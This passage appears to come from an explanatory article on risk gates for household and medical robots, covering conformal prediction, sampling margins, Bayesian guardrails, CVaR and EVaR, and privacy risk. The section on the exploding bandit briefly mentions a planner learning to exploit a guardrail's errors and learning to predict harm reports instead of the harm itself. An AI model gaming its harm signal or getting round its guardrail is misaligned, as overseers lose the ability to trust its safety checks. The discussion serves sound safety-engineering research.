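Conformal guarantees require future cases to resemble the examples. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. A new home, a new gripper or a growing toddler can all break it. *CORA* tries to correct for such changes by giving more weight to examples from the apps that people use most, but does not claim that this fully restores the guarantee. Weighting also requires knowing which differences matter. For example, weighting by room would not help if the toddler had learned to climb.

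The gate itself can cause the change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that robots behave differently when they update their safety margins, so the errors used to calculate the margins may no longer be typical. Similarly, if a stricter cutoff blocks the direct route past the toddler, the planner will propose other routes, which may be missing from the examples. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a simulated robot moving among people did not exactly meet its 99 percent safety target. The researchers attribute this to the imperfect neural network that set the robot's safety margin as it moved.

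New examples collected during use don't include actions the gate blocked. Samani and Atkeson suggest continuing to check a random sample of cases, so that the evidence isn't limited to actions the system took. A manufacturer could do this for misunderstood instructions, but not for tea trips the gate blocked.

The labels also have to be right. If the labellers miss half of the harmful actions, a five percent limit on labelled harm permits ten percent actual harm. *CORA* relied on a language model to judge many of its test results, and some of the judge's instructions were to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient. That avoids false alarms but tends to make a gate look safer than it is. For a household robot, labellers might also disagree about whether a near miss counts as harm.

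The guarantee is also an average over situations. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions, 50 of them near the toddler. If all 50 harm the child and the other 950 are harmless, the robot meets a five percent limit. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for any subgroup. Methods that adjust their limits during operation have a similar weakness. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes their guarantees as averages over time, so a robot could cause most of a year's permitted harm in its first month.

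A guarantee for every individual situation would be better, but *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) explains that no method can provide one from a finite number of examples without becoming useless. For a gate, that would mean refusing every action. The paper instead divides situations into groups and fits a separate cutoff for each. A household robot could have one cutoff for actions near a child and another for everything else. With a one percent limit, the group near a child would need at least 99 examples of its own, with no harmful action run in any of them. The guarantee would still be an average within that group, so the risk could be much higher for a child who moves unusually fast.

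### Adding a margin for error

The other approach keeps the ten percent cutoff and makes the estimate more cautious. The simplest way is to add a margin for sampling error. If *n* independent trials of an action have a true harm rate *p*, and the observed rate is *p̂*, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap between them:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

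Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable chance of error δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 trials and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. The observed rate must therefore be no more than about 5.7 percent to support a true rate of at most ten percent, so the tea trip, at nine percent, would fail.

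| Independent trials | Margin | Highest observed rate that supports a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | None |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 8.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 9.6% |

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use, but it gives the same margin whether harm is rare or common, so the margin is larger than necessary when harm is rare. With 1,000 trials, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would allow an observed rate of about eight percent. The difference between the methods matters far more at low cutoffs. For a limit of 0.02 percent, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 46 million trials even if none of them causes harm, while the exact method requires about 15,000.

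The margin also applies to only one kind of action in one kind of situation. For the margins to hold for 1,000 kinds at once, δ can be divided by 1,000, which widens each margin to 7.3 points. Each kind then needs its own 1,000 trials, a million in all, and an observed rate of no more than 2.7 percent. In practice, estimates for kinds with too few trials rely on the assumption that similar situations have similar risks, and a sampling margin doesn't allow for errors in that assumption.

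### A risk gate for insulin

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how estimation error changes what a cutoff means. Its main example is a controller that chooses insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients every three minutes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the controller cannot measure what the patient has eaten. It uses recent readings and doses to predict the near-term risk of each possible dose, removes every dose with a risk score above 0.25 and chooses the best of the rest. If every dose scores above 0.25, it chooses the one with the lowest score.

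The analysis assumes that, with high probability, every risk estimate is within ε of the true risk. A dose that passes a cutoff *c* can then have a true risk of up to *c* + ε. With Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 samples, a 25 percent cutoff would allow a true risk of up to 29.3 percent. To limit the true risk to 25 percent, a designer has to subtract ε from the cutoff, but this controller compares its scores directly with 0.25.

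Assuming that every estimate is accurate leaves most of the problem unsolved. Liu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality as an example of how to get ε, but by itself it covers only one situation at a time. It also requires independent samples, and successive readings from one patient are closely related, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 separate cases. They acknowledge this and suggest using a smaller effective sample size. They set the 0.25 by hand.

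Over 14 simulated days, the controller kept adult patients' blood sugar in the target range 82.0 percent of the time, the best of the seven methods tested. But their blood sugar was too low 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for PPO, a standard learning method with no risk gate. Low blood sugar is the harm in the researchers' safety analysis, so this result is disappointing, although with only ten adult patients the difference could be due to chance. Adolescents' blood sugar was too low less often with the gated controller than with PPO, at 11.2 percent of the time compared with 13.8.

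In 98.12 percent of steps, the risk score fell on the same side of 0.25 as a score the researchers calculated afterward by putting the actual blood-sugar readings into the same formula. This agreement shows that the controller predicted the next reading well, but it does not show that a quarter of the doses rated 0.25 led to low blood sugar.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A sampling margin allows for chance error in the data, but an estimate can also be wrong because the robot misunderstands the situation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a guardrail that uses several theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. Each theory's weight rises when it predicts new observations better than the others do. Here is an invented set of theories for the tea trip.

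| Theory | Weight | Chance of a burn if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The toddler will stay on the rug | 70% | 2% |
| The toddler will follow the robot | 25% | 16% |
| The gripper cannot hold this mug | 5% | 72% |

The weighted average is 1.4 + 4 + 3.6 = 9 percent, so an ordinary gate with a ten percent cutoff allows the trip. The cautious guardrail instead uses the highest chance of a burn under any theory that remains plausible, and rejects the trip if that chance is above the cutoff.

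The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines which theories count as plausible. (It is unrelated to the harm limit in the conformal formula.) The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α at 0.1, it keeps the first two theories, uses 16 percent and rejects the trip. With α at 0.04, it also keeps the faulty gripper and uses 72 percent. With α at 0.3, it keeps only the theory that the toddler is on the rug, so it runs the trip using a cautious estimate of two percent, which is lower than the plain average.

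Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the guardrail rarely underestimates the risk. Write *I*<sub>α</sub> for the set of plausible theories and *P*(*i*\*) for the weight that the true theory had before any observations. If α < δ*P*(*i*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

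for every action at every moment. The observations come from the true theory, so its weight is unlikely to collapse. The chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is below that level, the true theory stays in the set, and the maximum cannot be lower than the true theory's own figure.

Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one doesn't need independent or exchangeable data, which suits a robot whose actions affect what it sees next. But the true theory has to be on the list from the start. If nobody included the possibility that the toddler can reach the counter, caution about the other theories won't make up for the omission. The list therefore has to be long, which gives each theory a small starting weight. If the true theory starts at one in 1,000 and δ is five percent, α must be below 0.00005. The guardrail may then have to account for a theory with a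 weight of only about one in 20,000.

For independent data, the paper also has a simpler rule that uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. In the tea example, that is the theory that the toddler follows the robot, at 16 percent. The rule is guaranteed to be cautious enough once there is enough data, but the proof doesn't specify how much.

### The exploding bandit

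Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine, called a bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, randomly set to present or absent. An arm's average reward is the number of its present features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories and learns from each reward.

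The machine explodes if a single reward is too high, which ends the episode and counts as a death. The researchers set the explosion threshold at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so the arms it finds most attractive are also the most dangerous. The researchers chose this setup to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

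An episode lasts up to 25 turns. On each turn, the guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above the cutoff, and the episode ends if no arm remains. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several cutoffs.

| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | True probability of an explosion | Almost no deaths at low cutoffs, many at 0.1 |
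| Weighted average | Average over all theories | No deaths at low cutoffs, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Cautious, α near 0 | Highest among many theories | Rejects almost everything, with few deaths and little reward |
| Cautious, middling α | Highest among fewer theories | Similar to the weighted average |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Usually just the most probable theory | Rarely rejects anything, with frequent deaths |
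| Rule for independent data | Theory with the highest product of weight and harm | Nearly as restrictive as α near 0 |

The "cheating" guardrail uses the true probability of harm, which no real guardrail has, so it serves as a comparison. With a cutoff of 0.1, it still let the agent die often. The researchers note that 25 actions that each have a 10 percent chance of causing death carry a combined chance of about 93 percent. Better estimates cannot fix this, because the guardrail was already applying its cutoff to the true probabilities.

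The cautious guardrail with α near 0 has the opposite problem. It kept the agent alive mainly by stopping it from playing, even when the cutoff was generous, because with so many theories in the set, at least one usually predicted an explosion. A household robot with this guardrail would avoid spilling tea mainly by rarely carrying it.

A moderate α did no better overall than the simple average, sometimes leading to more deaths and sometimes to less reward. With a large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions, but these were mainly the less dangerous ones. It usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50 percent chance of an explosion. A manufacturer that reported only how often its guardrail was cautious enough could therefore miss errors on the actions that mattered most.

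The bandit is also an easy case because the true theory is always on the list and a computer can calculate all 1,024 weights exactly. There are too many possible theories about a home to list, so a neural network would have to approximate both the weights and the search for the most cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for errors in that approximation and how to stop a planner from learning to exploit them. They also point out that "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" are different theories that fit the data equally well until the recording fails. If the robot's only evidence of burns is a parent pressing a button, it may learn to predict button presses rather than burns.

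*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) allows for estimation error by setting a conservative threshold for its guardrail on an AI predictor. The guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. On this scale, a rise from one to two percent is a much larger change than a rise from 50 to 51 percent. According to the paper, cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis, and a guardrail for actions needs a conservative default.

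## Tail risk and the severity a cutoff ignores

A single probability cutoff ignores how severe a harm would be, even when the probabilities are accurate. If one action has a nine percent chance of bruising someone and another has a nine percent chance of killing someone, a ten percent cutoff allows both. Separate cutoffs for different severity categories help, but they still treat all harms within a category alike. Measures of tail risk, the risk from rare but very severe outcomes, take the size of the loss into account.

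### Value at risk and the worst tenth of cases

Let *Z* be the loss from an action, with zero for no harm, and let α be the share of worst cases that concerns the designer, here ten percent. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}$$

Banks call this the 90 percent value at risk when α is ten percent. If losses cannot be negative, it is zero exactly when the probability of any loss is at most ten percent. A ten percent cutoff is therefore the same as requiring the 90 percent value at risk to be zero.

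Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst α of cases. It averages the value at risk over all the smaller tails:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_{\tau}(Z)\,d\tau$$

If an action has a nine percent chance of a loss *L* and otherwise causes no loss, then *L* occurs in nine-tenths of the worst tenth of cases, so CVaR is 0.9*L*. The table gives both measures for this case and for the running example, using the earlier losses for a bump and a burn.

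| Action | Value at risk | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 9% chance of a loss of 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 9% chance of a loss of 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Cushion: 12% chance of a loss of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tea: 9% chance of a loss of 5,000 | 0 | 4,500 |

Value at risk ranks the cushion as more dangerous than the tea, but a gate that required CVaR to be at most 1 would pass the cushion and stop the tea.

Much of this improvement comes simply from counting the loss. When harm has a probability below ten percent and every other outcome has no loss, CVaR over the worst tenth is ten times the expected loss. Limiting CVaR to 10 is the same as limiting the expected loss to 1, and for a burn both amount to a cutoff of 0.02 percent. CVaR adds information beyond the expected loss when small losses are common. An action that is certain to cause a loss of 450 has the same expected loss as the tea trip, but its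 CVaR is 450, while the tea trip's is 4,500.

CVaR also ignores how losses are distributed within the tail. Over the worst 10 percent of cases, a 9 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.009 percent chance of losing a million both have a CVaR of 900. Over the worst 0.1 percent, their CVaRs are 1,000 and 90,000, so the choice of tail can matter as much as the choice of measure.

### Six axioms for a robot's risk measure

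Majumdar and Pavone proposed in 2017 that roboticists choose a risk measure by first agreeing on properties that any sensible measure must have. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the possible costs. The robot's risk is the size of this deposit. They state the required properties as six axioms, most borrowed from finance.

| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit |
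|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome needs at least as large a deposit |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If the two robots' costs rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum |
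| Law invariance | Two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit |

Value at risk violates only subadditivity, the axiom that combined risk must not exceed the sum of the separate risks. A chance constraint has the same problem because it limits value at risk. Suppose two robots each have an independent nine percent chance of causing a loss *L*, and the cutoff is ten percent. Each robot alone has a value at risk of zero. Together, they have a 17.2 percent chance of causing at least one loss, so their joint value at risk is *L*, which exceeds the sum of zero. CVaR satisfies the axiom because it is 0.9*L* for each robot and about 1.08*L* for both, less than the sum of 1.8*L*.

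Another example from Majumdar and Pavone shows that value at risk ignores how severe the worst outcomes are. One controller produces a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Another produces a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30 percent level, value at risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised it would choose the second.

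The six axioms exclude some measures but don't determine a single one. They allow expected cost, which doesn't reflect how losses are spread, and worst possible cost, which doesn't reflect how likely losses are. Every measure that satisfies the axioms is a weighted mix of CVaRs over tails of different sizes, so the designer still has to choose the weights. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning them from how people judge risk in the same kind of task.

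### Whether the axioms suit injuries

The argument assumes that all costs are in money, but a deposit that can pay for a broken vase can't undo a scar. CVaR depends on this assumption more than value at risk does. Value at risk only requires ranking the outcomes from best to worst, while CVaR requires averaging them, so someone has to decide how many bruises equal a death. Doubling that number nearly doubles the CVaR of any action whose main danger is death.

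Subadditivity favors spreading risk, which makes sense when one account pays for every failure but is less clearly right when different people get hurt. Suppose a robot works near two children, each with a nine percent chance of a burn. CVaR is 1.08*L* if the burns are independent and 1.8*L* if they always happen together. Parents may well dread the joint accident more, but each child's risk is nine percent either way. Law invariance goes further by requiring the same assessment whether the toddler suffers every burn or four people share them equally, as long as total harm has the same probability distribution. A designer who cares about fairness would have to compute the measure separately for each person.

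Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that subadditivity and comonotone additivity may not suit low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid's torso upright and its gaze on a target, because the robot cannot do one without the other. They also warn that a risk measure can give inconsistent answers over time. Suppose a robot must keep its CVaR, the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, at or below 500, and is about to open a door. The door is equally likely to lead to a room where the robot will certainly cause a loss of 500 or one where it has a five percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Once the door is open, CVaR is 500 in either room, so the robot may proceed. Before the door is open, CVaR is 625, so the robot must reject the plan even though it would be allowed to proceed in either room.

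The proposed fix is to apply the measure one step at a time, working backward from the end. In the example, that gives 500 at the door as well. The result is consistent but hard to explain, because a CVaR of CVaRs is not the average loss in any particular set of cases.

### Entropic value at risk

A more cautious measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), allows for errors in the probabilities. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives its formula:

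$$\mathrm{EVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \inf_{t>0}\left\{\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{E[e^{tZ}]}{\alpha}\right\}$$

The exponential gives large losses extra weight. EVaR is also the highest expected loss under any probability model whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's own model is at most −ln α. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability models differ. EVaR is never lower than CVaR or higher than the worst possible loss. The ratio of EVaR to CVaR rises quickly as harm becomes rarer. The table shows this for a burn with a loss of 5,000 and α at ten percent.

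| Chance of a burn | Value at risk | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 4,500 | About 4,900 |
| 1% | 0 | 500 | About 3,200 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 10 | About 1,700 |

At 0.02 percent, EVaR is about 170 times CVaR. A designer who switched from CVaR to EVaR and kept the same limit would get a far stricter gate.

But if the robot's model gives a disaster a probability of zero, EVaR stays the same however large the disaster is. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) demonstrates this with a five-outcome example and proposes a different measure that does respond to such a disaster. The paper also reports that when the robot's beliefs are well calibrated and the catastrophe is severe, a planner that simply minimises expected loss is nearly as cautious as it should be.

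### Planning and verification

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys how roboticists use these measures. A robot planning a route either minimises the route's tail risk or keeps that risk below a limit. One system computed the CVaR of hazards such as slopes and sudden drops for each patch of ground. It ran on wheeled and legged robots in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in tunnels and caves held by the US defence research agency DARPA. In simulation, the system took longer, safer routes when its engineers set it to be more risk-averse. It could also accept more risk when the robot was stuck. That is sensible for a robot alone in a cave, but a household robot that did the same would relax its limit when it had no safe option.

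The researchers also simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, walking between obstacles. The robot left the safe region when it had no safety filter or one based on the average outcome, but stayed inside with a filter based on CVaR. They then demonstrated the CVaR filter on the physical robot.

Verification means testing whether a finished system is safe enough. Akella and colleagues describe 50 randomised trials of a four-legged robot, all safe, which gave about 99.5 percent confidence that it would stay safe at least 90 percent of the time. This is a value-at-risk result, so it does not limit how bad the outcomes can be in the remaining 10 percent. The same method can bound CVaR or EVaR only if the testers know the largest possible loss.

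Another comparison used two programs that keep a simulated car in its lane, with 1,000 runs each. One learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a rule for keeping a system within a safe region. The control barrier program did better on average but had a worse tail, with a CVaR bound over the worst 15 percent of runs of 1.818, compared with 1.436 for the imitation program. A simple count of failures would also have favoured the imitation program, which stayed in its lane in 97.5 percent of runs, compared with 86.3 percent for the control barrier program. In a test of steering back towards the centre, the two programs succeeded equally often, but the tail of the safety margin favoured the control barrier program. Measuring by how much a robot passes or fails can therefore distinguish systems with identical pass rates, even when the measure is ordinary value at risk.

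### Tail limits against probability limits

Few experiments compare the two kinds of limit directly. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated drones flying among 20 moving obstacles, with 50 trials for each planner. The CVaR planner averaged the worst tenth of predicted collision costs.

| Planner | Drones that survived | Energy used |
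|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 99.6% | 213 J |
| Probability limit | 98.1% | 168 J |
| No model of uncertainty | 96.4% | 120 J |

The CVaR planner lost 0.4 percent of its drones, compared with 1.9 percent for the probability-limited planner. But the CVaR planner also used 27 percent more energy, so it may simply have been more cautious, and a stricter probability limit might have narrowed the gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a straight-line approximation that only the probability-limited planner used. With stationary obstacles, neither planner lost a drone. Survival rates also don't distinguish minor crashes from severe ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether CVaR prevents the worst crashes, which is the main argument for using it.

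The choice of tail changed the results too. Across tests with 15 to 35 obstacles, having the planner consider the worst ten percent of cases instead of the worst 90 percent raised average survival from 94.8 to 97.6 percent but increased energy use by 71 percent. The researchers recommend the worst 30 percent as a compromise, with 97.4 percent survival, but a household might weigh safety against battery life differently.

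*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) simulated an arm placing a box into a narrow slot. The box had 8.75 millimetres of clearance on each side, while the robot's initial estimate of the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 millimetres. With a CVaR limit on the worst half of cases, the arm succeeded in 55 percent of 11 trials and struck something in 27 percent. It succeeded in 73 percent with a limit on the worst ten percent of cases and in 82 percent with a limit on the worst five percent, and struck nothing under either limit. More caution made the robot safer and more successful, because collisions were one reason it failed.

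The chance-constrained baseline succeeded in 50 percent of trials, also with a contact rate of zero. Eleven trials cannot produce exactly 50 percent, so the baseline presumably had a different number of trials. It was a weak comparison because it planned for a single best guess of the slot's position, not the range of possible positions. The result supports taking uncertainty into account, but it is little evidence that CVaR is better than a well-made probability limit. The difference between 55 and 82 percent is also only three trials. Each control step took about 1.2 seconds to compute, some 24 times too long for real-time control.

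A CVaR limit cannot create safe options where a task has none. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested robots that learn by trial and error under a limit of 25 safety violations per run on average. On three simulated navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times that limit. One method met the limit with an average of 19 violations, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Under stricter limits on one of these tasks, including limits on CVaR, the robots nearly stopped doing the task, yet the worst tenth of runs still averaged more than about 130 violations.

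On simulated running and walking tasks, by contrast, several methods kept tail cost within the limit and still performed well, including some that penalised only average cost. Tetteh and Fleming found that tail control worked where runs that were both safe and successful were common. If every route from the kitchen to the sofa passes the toddler, a household robot will have few such runs, like the navigation robots, and moving the toddler out of the way will help more than changing the risk measure.

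### Rare losses and unstable estimates

Tail measures depend most on rare cases, so testers have little data for estimating them. Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy 100 times, so each estimate of the worst tenth is an average of ten runs. The planner by Enwerem and colleagues uses 16 possible slot positions for each movement, so its "worst five percent" is a single position and CVaR becomes a worst-case rule.

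Severe harms make CVaR much harder to estimate from trials. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone, a death counts as a loss of 500,000, and the action is otherwise harmless. Its true CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes is 500. In 1,000 trials, testers have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no deaths and so estimating a CVaR of zero. If they see one death, the estimate is 5,000, ten times too high. No set of 1,000 trials can give an estimate close to 500. An estimate of the probability of any harm would be just as uncertain, but its error would not be multiplied by the size of the loss.

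CVaR, the average loss in the tail, is infinite for some heavy-tailed losses, where extreme values are unusually common. The designer of a household gate can avoid this by setting a maximum loss, such as the loss assigned to a death, but the limit then depends heavily on that figure.

CVaR still requires the designer to choose fixed values for the share of cases, the limit and the scale of losses. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) says the user sets the share, typically to a small value such as 0.1, a round number that a designer might also choose for a probability cutoff.

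Robot planners often avoid choosing a limit by requiring the CVaR of a safety margin to be on the safe side of zero. Meeting this requirement also guarantees a probability limit, as *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) explains, but meeting a probability limit does not guarantee the CVaR requirement. Zero works as the threshold because clearance can be positive or negative. If half of the worst tenth of cases overlap an obstacle by 10 millimetres and the other half clear it by 12, the average is a clearance of 1 millimetre, and the robot may proceed with a five percent chance of collision. Injury severity is never negative, so requiring its CVaR to be zero would forbid every action with any chance of harm.

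### Banning whatever could kill

Nearly every action could kill someone, so a ban on all such actions would leave a robot almost nothing to do. A burn from the tea could be fatal, and a robot carrying laundry could trip someone at the top of the stairs. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. The ban would be simpler, though, because it doesn't require assigning a value to a life or averaging over a tail, and a family can understand it without mathematics.

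Suppose each of a robot's 50 daily actions has a one in a billion chance of causing a death. A strict ban would stop all 18,250 actions in a year to avoid a total risk of about 1 in 55,000. That risk is below the British regulator's upper limit for the public, though above the level it considers broadly acceptable. If the robot had been helping someone who would otherwise climb a ladder or carry boiling pans, the ban could cause more deaths than it prevented.

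In practice, a ban based on prediction becomes another probability cutoff, and its strictness depends on how much computing the planner does. A planner might simulate many futures and reject an action if anyone dies in any of them. With 16 simulated futures, an action with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a death would pass about 98 percent of the time. With 10,000, it would almost never pass. With ten million, the planner would reject almost every action with a one in a million chance of causing a death. *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for robots among moving obstacles, gives a related reason for preferring CVaR to the single worst simulation. One extreme or faulty sample can make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour when nearly all the other futures are safe.

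The robot also can't follow such a ban when both acting and refusing could kill. If someone is struggling to breathe, rushing an inhaler past the toddler could cause a fatal fall, but the person could die if the robot leaves the inhaler on the shelf.

A ban on named acts is more workable than a ban on possible outcomes. For example, a manufacturer could forbid the robot to carry boiling water within two metres of a child. The family would know the rule's effect in advance, which in most homes would be a minute's wait while someone moved the child. A similar rule would suit the inhaler poorly, because a minute's wait could be fatal.

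## Privacy harm under a probability cutoff

People can usually agree on whether a toddler has a burn, but it is much less clear what "a ten percent privacy risk" means. When the robot enters a bedroom with its camera on to fetch a charger, at least four events could count as the privacy harm. The eight percent in the running example is the chance of the first event. All the figures are invented.

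| Harm event | What happens | Chance per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera records someone undressed | 8% |
| Exposure | Someone who should not see the recording sees it | 0.04% |
| Inference | The robot works out a sensitive fact from harmless-looking objects | 30% |
| Consequence | The exposure harms the person, for example through blackmail | 0.004% |

The exposure figure assumes that one such recording in 200 reaches the wrong person, and the consequence figure assumes that one exposure in ten leads to further harm. A gate with a ten percent cutoff blocks the trip if inference counts as the harm and allows it otherwise. If the manufacturer counts only consequences, the risk is 1/2,500 of the cutoff.

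Many people would object to a camera filming them undressed even if nobody ever watched the film. One argument for counting only consequences is that a recording the robot deletes unseen may leave nobody worse off. *Privacy Engineering and Risk Management*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, covers a broad range of possible problems, including distress, identity theft and stalking after unauthorised access, and the stigma that people may feel when an agency collects extensive information before paying them benefits.

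Inference is the hardest of the four to classify. In *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that sees a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and concludes that someone has diabetes. They argue that the robot violates privacy when it draws and stores that conclusion, not when it sees the objects. Yet a robot that brings juice when someone's blood sugar drops needs the same conclusion, so whether the inference violates privacy must depend on the setting.

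### Breaches that are certain

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it comes from. Zhang and colleagues list five things that define those norms: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality. A robot respects the norms of care when it reports a person's blood-sugar reading to their nurse at the person's request, but breaks them if it mentions the reading to a dinner guest.

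A breach of this kind can be certain. If residents expect bedroom videos to stay in the home and the robot uploads them all to its manufacturer, every upload is a breach, even if no employee ever watches it. But a care robot that helps someone bathe may see them naked every time without any breach. A gate that predicts only whether the robot will capture nudity would stop it from helping with the bath, yet let it upload the bedroom video whenever the room was probably empty.

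The robot may still be uncertain about whether anyone is in the bedroom, which it can find out by knocking, or about what the residents consider acceptable. If one household in ten objects to a camera in the bedroom, a ten percent estimate of the chance of a breach may be accurate across all homes, but every trip into the bedroom is a breach for a household that objects.

Contextual integrity is less helpful when people in the same home follow different norms. Zhang and colleagues mention a parent who wants the robot to monitor a room and a teenager who wants privacy there. The theory identifies the disputed flow of information, from the teenager's room to the parent, but someone still has to decide whose norm applies. Norms for household robots are also so new that many families may not have any yet.

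### Harm that nobody reports

We can't test whether a privacy estimate is calibrated without knowing how often harm occurred, and much privacy harm is never discovered. A recording may leak years later, or a person may never learn why an insurer turned them down. Suppose residents discover only one in 20 breaches. An estimator fitted to their reports would rate a true risk of 40 percent at two percent, and later reports would seem to confirm the lower figure.

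NIST notes that problems from authorised uses of data may be less visible than those from unauthorised access. It gives the example of smart electricity meters, which some communities opposed mainly because the readings can reveal what people do at home, and less because someone might steal the data.

Recordings can also cause harm in combination. One clip of an empty hallway reveals almost nothing, but 200 clips can show a burglar when the family is out. If the gate rates each clip's probability of harm at 0.01 percent, they all pass. Even a limit on the total would miss the problem, because the ratings add up to only 2 percent. Each rating covers what one clip reveals by itself and leaves out what the clips reveal together.

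A probability cutoff also does not reflect how people weigh privacy risks. *Real-time Privacy Risk Evaluation and Enforcement* (CPS-VO, 2016) summarises research in which people perceived more risk when harm was more likely, but the type of information made a bigger difference. They were also more willing to share information about their activities than about their identity. Perhaps people handle probabilities poorly, or perhaps they consider some information off limits however small the chance of harm. The second explanation would support separate rules for each type of information.

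### Language models as judges of household privacy

A language model that estimates privacy risk needs at least to know what residents would mind. Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, tested this with 50 written scenes in which a home robot records something private. They built the scenes from features based on contextual integrity, such as the room, the people present, the robot's task and the kind of data, which might be a conversation, a document, a screen or a naked body.

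The researchers recruited 450 people in the United States, and each judged three scenes from the characters' point of view. Participants rated how concerned they would be, from 1 to 10, and answered 14 questions about what the robot should do next. Ten language models answered the same questions.

On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot should tell people that it has recorded them, nine of the ten models agreed with about 87 percent of the human answers. But six of those nine chose the more private option every time, so their score only reflects how often people chose that option too. On questions with three or more options, such as how long to keep the data, agreement ranged from 36 to 53 percent. The models' concern ratings were off by an average of 2.7 to 3.4 points, depending on the model.

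Telling a model how a person had scored on a general privacy questionnaire made little difference. But showing it that person's answers for one other scene raised average agreement on the multiple-option questions from about 48 to 60 percent. Some of this improvement may come from copying, since Grok 3, the best model overall, repeated the example's answers exactly in 41.9 percent of cases.

These models are now old, and Sullivan and colleagues point out that people might do no better at predicting one another's preferences. The study also measured preferences, not the probability of harm, so it can't show whether a model's "ten percent" is accurate. It does suggest that a gate needs options besides running or blocking an action. At every level of concern except the lowest, the most common preference was for the robot to switch off its sensors, which might let it still go to the charger with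 its camera off.

### Controls that learn from the household

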